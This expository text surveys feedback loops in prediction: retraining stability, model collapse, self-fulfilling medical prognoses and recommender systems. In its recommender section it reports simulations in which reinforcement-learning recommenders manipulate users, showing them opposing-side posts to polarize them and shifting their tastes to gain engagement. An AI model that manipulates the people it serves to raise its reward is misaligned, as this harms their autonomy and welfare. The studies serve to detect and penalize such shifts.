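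A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo et al., 2020) describes a service that predicts how long a trip will take in sun and in rain. A prediction of a long trip keeps drivers away, which shortens the trip. Suppose rain would add 20 minutes if nobody reacted to the forecast, and each predicted minute of delay removes half a minute of actual delay. If the model predicts 20 extra minutes, the actual delay is 10. After retraining, it predicts 10 and the actual delay is 15. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 13.3 after some overshooting. This stable model is also optimal because its predictions match the actual delay, so using them to steer drivers could not make them more accurate.

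### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the environment's sensitivity is small relative to the curvature of the loss. In symbols, the condition is

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, measured by the *earth mover's distance*, which is roughly the least effort needed to reshape one dataset into another. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β measures how strongly a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which makes this ratio an upper limit on the loop's gain.

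A small change in the data moves the best parameters only slightly if the loss is sharply curved, but can move them from one end of their range to the other if the loss has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which retraining alternates forever between −1 and 1, however weak the model's influence on the data is.

When the condition fails, retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge, although it still may. Perdomo and colleagues ran simulations with credit records for 18,357 people, who could adjust three of their ten recorded features, including the number of open credit lines, to appear less risky. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but did not converge when they were easy to change.

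Sometimes no stable model exists. In another of their examples, the model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Every prediction below 1/2 is too low and every other prediction is too high, so with retraining the prediction alternates between 0 and 1. The jump at 1/2 breaks the assumption that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon needed. Such jumps are common because institutions often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. In Wisconsin's public schools, for example, a student whose predicted chance of graduating falls just below the cutoff has a markedly better chance of graduating than one just above it.

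### Why a stable model can still do harm

A stable model fits its own data as well as any model could, but that fit doesn't measure whether the people in the data are better or worse off. In the coin example, the stable model predicts a default rate of 64.3% for the riskier group, and the bank observes exactly that rate. The bank couldn't tell from those figures that the rate would be 60% if the model treated everyone alike. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people never hear anything that challenges their beliefs.

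*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model becomes stable by losing users. A service makes the same prediction for everyone, but the right answer is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The groups begin with 70% and 30% of the users, and the group with the larger error shrinks. If the service refits its prediction to the current mix of users in each round, the amount by which the majority's share exceeds one half grows by 20% a round, and the minority is gone after six rounds. The final model is stable and makes no errors because only the majority group remains.

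In their other example, applicants can inflate their scores, and members of one group can do so much more than members of the other. True scores in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and applicants with at least 0.5 are qualified. Retraining raises the cutoff to 0.625 to account for the inflation. At that cutoff, the model classifies everyone in the first group correctly but only 88% of the second. It wrongly rejects nearly a quarter of the qualified applicants in the second group and makes no other errors. Jin and colleagues also show that common fairness corrections can stop retraining from converging when developers apply them in every round.

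If predictions influence outcomes strongly enough, several different predictions may be equally accurate but lead to outcomes that are better or worse for people. Accuracy alone would not settle which outcome to bring about. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) shows this for groups of people who respond to predictions about one another. A prediction can also be inaccurate because people acted on it successfully. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss schools that give extra help to students with a low predicted chance of graduating. If the help works, more of these students will graduate than predicted.

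### Strong influence and the results of 2026

The convergence condition covers only weak and gradual influence. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding even an approximately stable model can become intractable once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. In the worst case, the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which efficient algorithms probably do not exist. Cleverer retraining is therefore unlikely to find a single stable model in every case.

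One way around this difficulty is to use more than one model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) considers algorithms that update a model after each new observation. Such an algorithm has *no regret* if its average loss eventually becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. Suppose an institution keeps every model the algorithm has produced and picks one at random for each new person. The paper proves that this mixture becomes stable for any distribution map, including maps with jumps, meaning that no single model would have done better on average on the data the mixture produces. The proof works because a no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and a population that reacts to the model cannot produce worse data than such an opponent could.

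In the example with a jump at 1/2, if the developer retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest data, the predictions run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and approach 1/2. The swings die out, but the predictions are no more useful than a guess of 1/2 made without any data. A mixture could also give two identical students different predictions, a drawback the theorem does not cover.

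This approach can require many deployments, and each exposes people to a new model. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method whose number of deployments grows roughly as d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε here is the allowed departure from stability. Making the result ten times more precise adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total. If the loss is well behaved and the influence is weak enough for the original theory to apply, the developer can average the models in the mixture into a single stable one. The dependence on d limits the method, because a model with a million parameters could need millions of deployments.

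Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about ordinary retraining. Suppose that the time people spend watching a video depends partly on its quality, which the model cannot affect, and partly on the model's own prediction:

average watch time = α × quality + β × prediction

In this formula, β is the strength of the model's influence. Each round of retraining multiplies any deviation by β, so retraining diverges if this factor, the gain, is above 1. Developers often add a penalty δ on large predictions, which reduces the gain to β/(1 + δ). A large enough penalty makes retraining converge for any positive β. The final predictions are too large or too small, but they are proportional to quality, so the videos end up in the right order. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on quality, where repeated retraining still eventually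 settles on quality. At a gain of 0.9, it takes about seven rounds to halve the initial error.

The result is weaker when the model influences some items more than others. Take two videos whose quality contributes 1.0 and 0.8 to watch time, with β equal to 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1.25 and 2, so the worse video ranks first. A penalty above 1.2 would restore the right order, but the platform would need to know how its influence varies between videos to choose it. Hardt also assumes that every kind of item continues to appear in the data. The urn model of policing violates that assumption in the long run, when one area stops receiving patrols.

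Hardt's analysis offers a practical way to measure a model's influence. In the coin example, the first three trained models have θ = 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139. The second change is 0.3 times the first, so ε is 0.3. The bank can then calculate how much the groups would differ without its predictions: μ = 0.13 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.1. This requires plenty of data and an environment that does not change for other reasons in the meantime.

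### Generative models trained on their own output

Language models are part of a similar loop, because people publish model-generated text and developers collect it from the web to train later models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that training on such text indiscriminately causes irreversible defects, because the rare parts of the original data disappear. They named this *model collapse* and showed it in language models and two simpler kinds of generative model. Their language experiment used OPT-125m, which was very small even then.

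Chance alone can produce this effect. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 of the phrases in the original text, and the next model trains on a sample of 1,000 phrases, there is a 37% chance that the phrase does not appear in the sample. A later model that trains only on generated text then cannot recover it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two further sources of error that build up over generations: a model may be unable to represent the full distribution, and the training procedure may not find the best fit.

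How fast collapse happens depends on how it is defined. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) examines a simple model in which each generation samples from the last until only one outcome is left. The expected number of generations is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy, or variety, of the original distribution. Developers use such large datasets that this kind of total collapse is practically no threat. Rare content can disappear much sooner, given the 37% chance of loss in a single generation.

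The most severe experiments replaced all the data in every generation. Developers usually keep their old data, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when generated data accumulated alongside the original real data. Hardt gives a simple account of why real data help. Let P* be the true distribution of the next word, P(t) the model's version of it, and λ the share of generated text in each new training set, with fresh human text making up the rest. If the model fits its training data perfectly, then

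P(t+1) − P* = λ(P(t) − P*)

The gain is λ, so even with 90% generated text the model's error shrinks by a tenth in each round. With λ = 1, the error neither grows nor shrinks. Collapse therefore requires the fresh errors that enter whenever a model learns from a limited sample, which this equation leaves out. As a rough calculation, suppose each round adds an independent random error with variance v. The total variance settles at v/(1 − λ²), which is about 5.3v when λ is 0.9, but it grows without limit when λ is 1.

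In this model, keeping all the old generated text prevents collapse but slows recovery from early errors. If a tenth of the text added in each round is fresh human text and nothing is thrown away, Hardt's formula implies that the initial error shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1. Each halving of the error therefore requires about 1,000 times as many rounds.

*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a result that sounds much more alarming, a proof of "strong model collapse" in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. This does not necessarily contradict the more reassuring results, because a model's error can stay bounded but stop falling as developers add data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition of collapse.

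In practice, models also learn from one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network with arrows from each source of data to the models that learn from it. A model counts as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. A model that learns only from itself collapses, and it can also make a second model that learns from it collapse, even if the second model has a stable source as well. No model collapses if every model receives information from a stable source, directly or through other models. Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and a broader class of statistical models, and their experiments with real data use small image collections, so the exact condition may not carry over to large language models.

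By 2026, developers were deliberately using synthetic data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes continued use of real human data as the standard protection against collapse. Developers can also protect against it by checking generated answers and training on the correct ones. Like fresh human text, a reliable check adds information from outside the loop. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the existing remedies assume that a developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels that show which examples are correct. A developer who collects unlabelled text from the open web may have none of these.

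## Accurate medical predictions that harm patients

Doctors use a prognosis, a forecast of how an illness will turn out, to decide on treatment. The treatment affects the outcome, which the hospital then compares with the forecast to judge the forecast's accuracy. A prognostic model can therefore influence the evidence about its own accuracy, even if nobody retrains it.

How doctors respond to a prediction determines whether the model then looks better or worse. Fybish and Susnjak point out that staff may prevent a patient's predicted early return to hospital, while doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient who is predicted to die. Doctors also withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook when the treatment is scarce, like ventilators in a pandemic, or hard to bear. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare such patients treatment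 that is probably futile.

### Harm that improves a model's score

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual check on a deployed model can miss harm of this kind. The check uses the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks patients. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

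The paper calls a model *harmful* for a group of patients if their average outcome is worse than under the earlier treatment policy. It calls a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This definition of self-fulfilling is narrower than the everyday one because it concerns how well the model ranks patients, not whether each prediction comes true.

A hypothetical case shows how a model can be both accurate and harmful. A cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Patients with these tumours lose a treatment that would have helped them and die sooner. This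 widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model ranks patients at least as well as before.

The theorem behind this example assumes that patients differ in a single yes-or-no feature and that the mix of patients stays the same. Before the model was deployed, doctors ignored this feature and treated either everyone or no one. With the model, they treat only the group whose prediction is above a threshold. If that group is the one with the better outlook, and the treatment does not reduce survival in either group, the model's AUC cannot fall. If the hospital used to treat everyone and the treatment helped the group that loses it, the model is also harmful. Both conclusions hold regardless of the model's original accuracy.

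### A worked example

In a constructed example, 200 patients are split into two equal groups, A and B. At first everyone receives a treatment, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B survive. A model learns these rates correctly. The hospital then reserves the treatment for patients with a predicted survival of at least 50%. Group B no longer receives it, and survival in that group falls to 15%.

| | Before the model | With the model |
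|---|---|---|
| Survival in group A | 60% | 60% |
| Survival in group B | 40% | 15% |
| Survivors among 200 patients | 100 | 75 |
| Share of survivors who were in group A | 60% | 80% |
| Share of deaths that were in group B | 60% | 68% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Because the model makes only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of the two shares above it in the table. A team that monitors the AUC reports an improvement, although 25 more patients die. Even if the treatment were less powerful and survival in group B fell only to 30%, the AUC would still rise, to 0.65. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

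The first deployment causes the 25 deaths, which would occur even if nobody looked at the results. The feedback adds to the harm because the results count as evidence for the model. This gives the hospital a reason to keep using it, and the next 200 patients face the same policy.

### Calibration and retraining

Checking the model's calibration, a second common test, would detect the change in this example. A model is well calibrated if its predicted rates match the observed ones. For example, 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival should survive. The model still predicts 40% survival for group B, but only 15% survive. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, researchers assess calibration much less often than the AUC.

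The mismatch also does not show what caused it. The model seems too optimistic about group B, so the obvious remedy is to retrain it. The retrained model correctly predicts 15%, and both checks now give good results, but group B still receives no treatment. In performative prediction, such a model is called stable.

A model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment, without retraining, has not changed the outcome it predicts. If the model predicts survival, calibration before deployment means that its prediction for each group equals the group's old survival rate, and calibration afterwards means that the same prediction equals the new rate, so the two rates must be equal. Either the group's treatment did not change, or the change made no difference to survival.

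Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which slightly overstates the result. A model that leads doctors to stop a treatment with severe side effects and no survival benefit helps patients, even though survival doesn't change. The proof also holds only if each group has its own prediction. If two groups share a prediction, a new policy could prevent deaths in one and cause equally many in the other without changing the model's calibration.

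Retraining can lower a model's survival predictions for the kinds of patients it has already excluded from treatment. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that withholds ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, from anyone whose predicted survival is below 10%. Using data from 2015 to 2020, the model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient does not get ECMO and dies. After retraining on data that include such deaths, the model predicts 0% survival for similar patients.

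Retraining makes the exclusion harder to reverse. If the hospital lowered its cutoff to 5%, a patient with a prediction of 9% would qualify, but a patient with a prediction of 0% would not qualify under any cutoff. ECMO may also improve, and the data would not show this because none of the excluded patients receive it. These figures are illustrative, and in a real hospital the prediction would probably stay above zero because doctors make exceptions and some patients may survive without ECMO.

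### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A useful model can look inaccurate for a similar reason. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns when a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. When doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure stays up, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Effective treatment therefore makes the model appear less accurate, and staff may stop trusting it.

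In another hypothetical example, 40% of a high-risk group and 10% of an equally large low-risk group go into shock without early treatment. A model that tells the groups apart has an AUC of 0.70. If its warnings lead to treatment that reduces the high-risk group's rate to 15%, the number of cases halves, but the AUC drops to 0.56.

Retraining could then undo the benefit. The new model would predict 15% for the high-risk group, and if doctors act only on predictions above 20%, they would no longer give these patients early treatment. The rate would return to 40%, the next retrained model would predict high risk again, and the hospital could alternate indefinitely between giving early treatment and withholding it.

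A change in AUC therefore means little unless one knows whom doctors treated before. Under the conditions of their theorem, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what it implies in each case:

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
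| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Treatment changes for only one group in each row. A higher AUC means the gap between the groups has widened, so either the group with the better outlook has improved or the other has got worse. Which of these happened depends on the earlier policy. In practice, the AUC can also fall because a model works badly at a new hospital. The paper recommends using the table only to review models that hospitals have already adopted without a proper evaluation.

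Treatment can also lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, analyse AUC estimates that include patients who received a preventive treatment. Their formula implies that giving the highest risk scores to the patients whom the treatment helps most lowers a model's estimated AUC, because those patients often avoid the predicted outcome. A worse model that fails to identify these patients as high-risk can therefore receive a higher estimate.

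### Simulations of repeated retraining

Retraining can extend the harm to patients the first model would not have harmed. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, where about 10% of the patients died. In the simulation, if the model wrongly predicts death for a patient who would have survived, doctors switch to palliative care and the patient dies, which makes the prediction look correct in the record. A wrong prediction of survival leaves the record unchanged, because the patient gets treatment but dies anyway.

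The false positive rate is how often the model predicts death for patients who would survive. Adam and colleagues initially set it at 20%. After each retraining, they adjusted the model's threshold to return the rate to 20% on the available records, including the altered ones. On separate, unaltered records, the true rate kept rising over 50 updates if doctors trusted every prediction, while a simple model's AUC stayed steady.

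A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model always ranks patients in the same order and each update uses only the latest records. In the first round, the model wrongly predicts death for 20 of every 100 would-be survivors, and they die. The other 80 appear in the records as survivors. To reach a false positive rate of 20% on those records, the hospital moves the threshold so that the model also predicts death for 16 of the 80. Among new patients, the model then wrongly predicts death for 36 of every 100 would-be survivors. That number rises to 49, 59 and 67 in the next three rounds. The AUC doesn't change, because the model still ranks patients in the same order.

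If doctors follow only a fraction γ of the predictions of death, the false positive rate r develops as

r(t+1) = 0.2 + 0.8γ r(t)

The gain is 0.8γ, where γ is how much doctors trust the model. The rate levels off at 33% when γ = 0.5 and at 71% when γ = 0.9, and it reaches 100% only when trust is complete (γ = 1). Adam and colleagues also found that the effect was considerably weaker when doctors were sceptical.

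The false positive rate also rose more slowly when each update used all the data since the beginning. Retraining on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research on data from the same hospital had recommended it for keeping up with changes in record-keeping. In another comparison, a model trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated had a higher AUC than one that Adam and colleagues updated every year on records its predictions had influenced.

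Adam and colleagues call their scenario a worst-case analysis, and it is extreme. With a death rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 20%, the first model would raise the number of deaths per 100 patients from 10 to 28. A hospital would notice this long before the fiftieth update. A simple statistical test in the paper detected the loop after between 20 and 440 new records by checking for a rise in the share of deaths that the model predicted.

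Later simulations assume that doctors use predictions to save patients. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) used data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one simulation, doctors prevented 5% of the deaths that a model had correctly predicted. After one retraining, the model's AUC dropped from 0.82 to 0.74, and its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly identified, dropped from 44% to 27%. The simulation also assumed that 1% of reassuring predictions led to neglect and a worse outcome, which may account for part of the decline.

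Using one model can also make patient data less reliable for training another. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death. Using the model prevented some deaths, so the records included patients who had dangerous signs but survived. When doctors in the simulation prevented half of the kidney injuries that the model correctly predicted, a new model for predicting death had an AUC of 0.83 instead of 0.86.

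A study of a system in use suggests a smaller effect. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented deterioration. They then simulated retraining the model with prevention rates in the estimated range. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up.

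### Evidence from hospitals

No published study appears to have shown that a deployed algorithm harmed patients through this loop. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described feedback loops that amplify bias as not yet observed in healthcare. Later work consists mostly of theory, invented examples and simulations. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, and even the Toronto study only simulated the retraining.

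The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because hospital records do not show how patients would have fared with a different treatment. A model's contribution is also hard to establish. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that a doctor whose decision matches a model's recommendation might have made the same decision without it. A trial that gives the model to only some doctors would avoid this problem.

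Developers in Scotland faced this risk when they updated SPARRA, a national system that estimates each person's chance of an emergency hospital admission over the next year. Health authorities have calculated version 3 scores every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can see them. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was trained on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already act on version 3. If extra care kept some high-risk patients out of hospital, the new model would underestimate the danger of their condition, and replacing the old score could divert that care away from them.

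Adam and colleagues mention a similar error in a model of deaths from pneumonia, which learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. The usual explanation is that hospitals gave those patients more intensive care. Liley and colleagues describe the underestimation in SPARRA as a potential hazard and propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which would slightly reduce accuracy.

The best field evidence concerns predictions by doctors, who can create the same loop without an algorithm. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts reviewed each of these deaths and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital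 alive if life support had continued. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did.

These figures do not show that most of the patients could have recovered. A 1% chance is small, and in 85.8% of the cases every expert put the chance below 10%. However, the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Research that counts all these deaths as proof of a hopeless prognosis will make the outlook for later patients seem worse than it is, and a model trained on such records would learn the same bias. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

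Doctors occasionally continue life support for reasons unrelated to the patient's chances of recovery, which reveals an outcome that would otherwise go unrecorded. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of decisions about patients with severe brain injuries, cites cases in which patients survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal to allow for organ donation.

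## Recommendation systems and the people they influence

A recommendation system acts on its users directly, whereas a medical prediction affects a patient only through what doctors do with it. The system determines which posts, videos or products each person sees and in what order, and people's reactions become data for its later recommendations.

Social media platforms typically rank items by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Twitter (now X), which in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes. As these reactions train each new version of the ranking, users' tastes may gradually shift, and the people who write posts and make videos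 may gradually produce more of whatever ranks highly.

### Three reasons why clicks can rise

Suppose a platform knows nothing about a new user in January and shows her randomly chosen political posts. She clicks on 10% of them. By June the platform is choosing posts for her, and she clicks on 20%. The platform may have learned which political posts she already liked, her taste may have changed, or writers may have started to produce posts that attract more clicks. Nobody could tell which of these happened from the click rates alone.

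A test in June could separate them. The platform would show her random samples of January's posts and June's posts, with no ranking:

| What changed | Clicks on January's posts | Clicks on June's posts |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's knowledge of her taste | 10% | 10% |
| Her taste | Above 10% | Above 10% |
| What writers produce | 10% | Above 10% |

Even if all three changes happened together, the clicks on January's posts would isolate the change in taste. A real test would need posts that do not become outdated, because old news loses its appeal.

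Most people want a recommender to measure a fixed taste more accurately. It can still serve them badly when engagement is a poor proxy for what they value, even if their tastes never change.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Milli and colleagues tested this proxy on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order.

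The posts the algorithm chose were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than those in the chronological feed, each by 0.24 standard deviations (SD). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average post would score higher on each measure than about 59% of the chronological posts. The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political posts. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD).

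Participants also said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. Overall, they preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological feed by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm was on. So for political posts, the ranking raised engagement while giving people less of what they said they wanted.

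Stated preferences have drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's 20 or so posts by stated preference, anger and partisan hostility fell, but mostly because posts from the other side dropped out, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

The study compared the feeds at a single point in time, so it could not detect a change in taste. It may also understate the algorithm's influence. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so the chronological feed already reflected some of its earlier choices.

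### How changing the user can earn more reward

Researchers call a recommender *myopic* if it maximizes only the user's next reaction. Platforms have increasingly turned to reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns more reward. This allows a system to maximize engagement over a long period, so it can gain by showing something unpopular now if that makes the user easier to satisfy later.

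A hypothetical user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing posts, and every right-wing post she sees raises her click rate on left-wing posts by five percentage points, up to a maximum of 75%. A myopic system always shows her left-wing posts and gets an average of 12 clicks from 30 posts. A system that maximizes total clicks does better by starting with seven right-wing posts. Those get only 0.7 clicks on average, but the 23 left-wing posts that follow get 17.25, for a total of about 18.

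Whether showing a right-wing post increases total clicks depends on the length of the horizon. The first right-wing post loses 0.3 clicks immediately and adds 0.05 to each left-wing post that follows, so by itself it increases the total only if more than six such posts follow. The system only has to detect that one order of posts gets more clicks than another, which requires no concept of persuasion or politics.

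Apart from the five-point increase, these figures come from a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They imagine a world in which recommendations have no effect on people's preferences. By their definition, an algorithm exploits *user tampering* if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in that world.

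Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three sources of posts: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. Posts from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on posts from their own side. They trained a recommender with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, in sessions of 30 posts. The recommender had access to the user's clicks but not to their preferences.

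The trained system showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for about the first quarter of a session, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, although these earned few clicks, and then mainly left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not do this with the centrist user, whose preferences its recommendations could not change. It used the same strategy with left-wing and right-wing users who had not been part of the training.

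The tampering strategy earned only slightly more clicks than a simpler method, which showed random posts for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. The simpler method probably polarized users a little as well, since some of its random posts came from the opposing side. Repeated training runs still arrived at the tampering strategy, because this form of Q-learning converges on the strategy with the highest reward, even when the difference is small. The deep-learning versions that large platforms use are not guaranteed to do so.

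The simulation shows that an ordinary training method can discover such a strategy if one exists, but not that one does, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users. They based this effect on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, but other field experiments have found the opposite.

### Making tastes easier to predict

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied a different incentive. Its simulation represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle. Most users started near 130°, but users with tastes at 80° or 270° chose less randomly, so a recommender could satisfy them more reliably. Users gradually adapted their tastes to the content they expected to see.

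A recommender trained to maximize long-run engagement moved users far from their initial tastes and made their tastes similar. A recommender that maximized only immediate engagement moved them in the same direction, but less. To judge whether such shifts were good for users, Carroll and colleagues also scored the items users had chosen by the tastes they had at the start and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

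| Recommender | Score by current tastes (engagement) | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but its users ended up with items that they would originally have found worthless. The system in the last row, trained to do well on all three scores at once, kept users' preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was 30% compared with the long-horizon system without a penalty, which would probably matter to a company that sells advertising.

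Carroll and colleagues tested a way for platforms to predict such shifts before deploying a new recommender. They fitted a model of users to 7,500 simulated histories from other recommenders, then used it to forecast how tastes would change under the new one. The forecasts ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the damage. For a long-horizon system trained on the model's simulated users, the model forecast a total of 7.17 for the three scores, but the true total was 3.36.

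Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and they note that nobody had yet measured how often such harmful shifts occur in practice. Their myopic recommender also shows that a short horizon is not a complete remedy, because it still changed users even though it was not rewarded for doing so.

### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

Experiments on real platforms have mostly measured political attitudes rather than tastes in content. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranking to a feed that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms,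 and less uncivil content on Facebook. Surveys over the following three months showed no significant effect on polarization or political attitudes.

This is good evidence that switching off a ranking algorithm for a few months does little to change people's politics. It's weaker evidence about the algorithm's earlier effects, because the participants had already been using it.

A later experiment on X tested the effects of switching the algorithm on (moving users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed) and off (the reverse). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. At the start, 24% of participants were using the chronological feed. The table gives the effects of each switch in standard deviations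 (SD), compared with people who stayed on the same feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

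The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the others are. People whose algorithm was switched on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The comparison for switching it off involved about three times as many people, so a shortage of data does not explain the null results there.

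Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, and people who were switched to it became more likely to follow conservative political activists. Those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, which contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. Switching the algorithm off does not undo those follows. The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that the environment has no memory, and a list of followed accounts violates that assumption.

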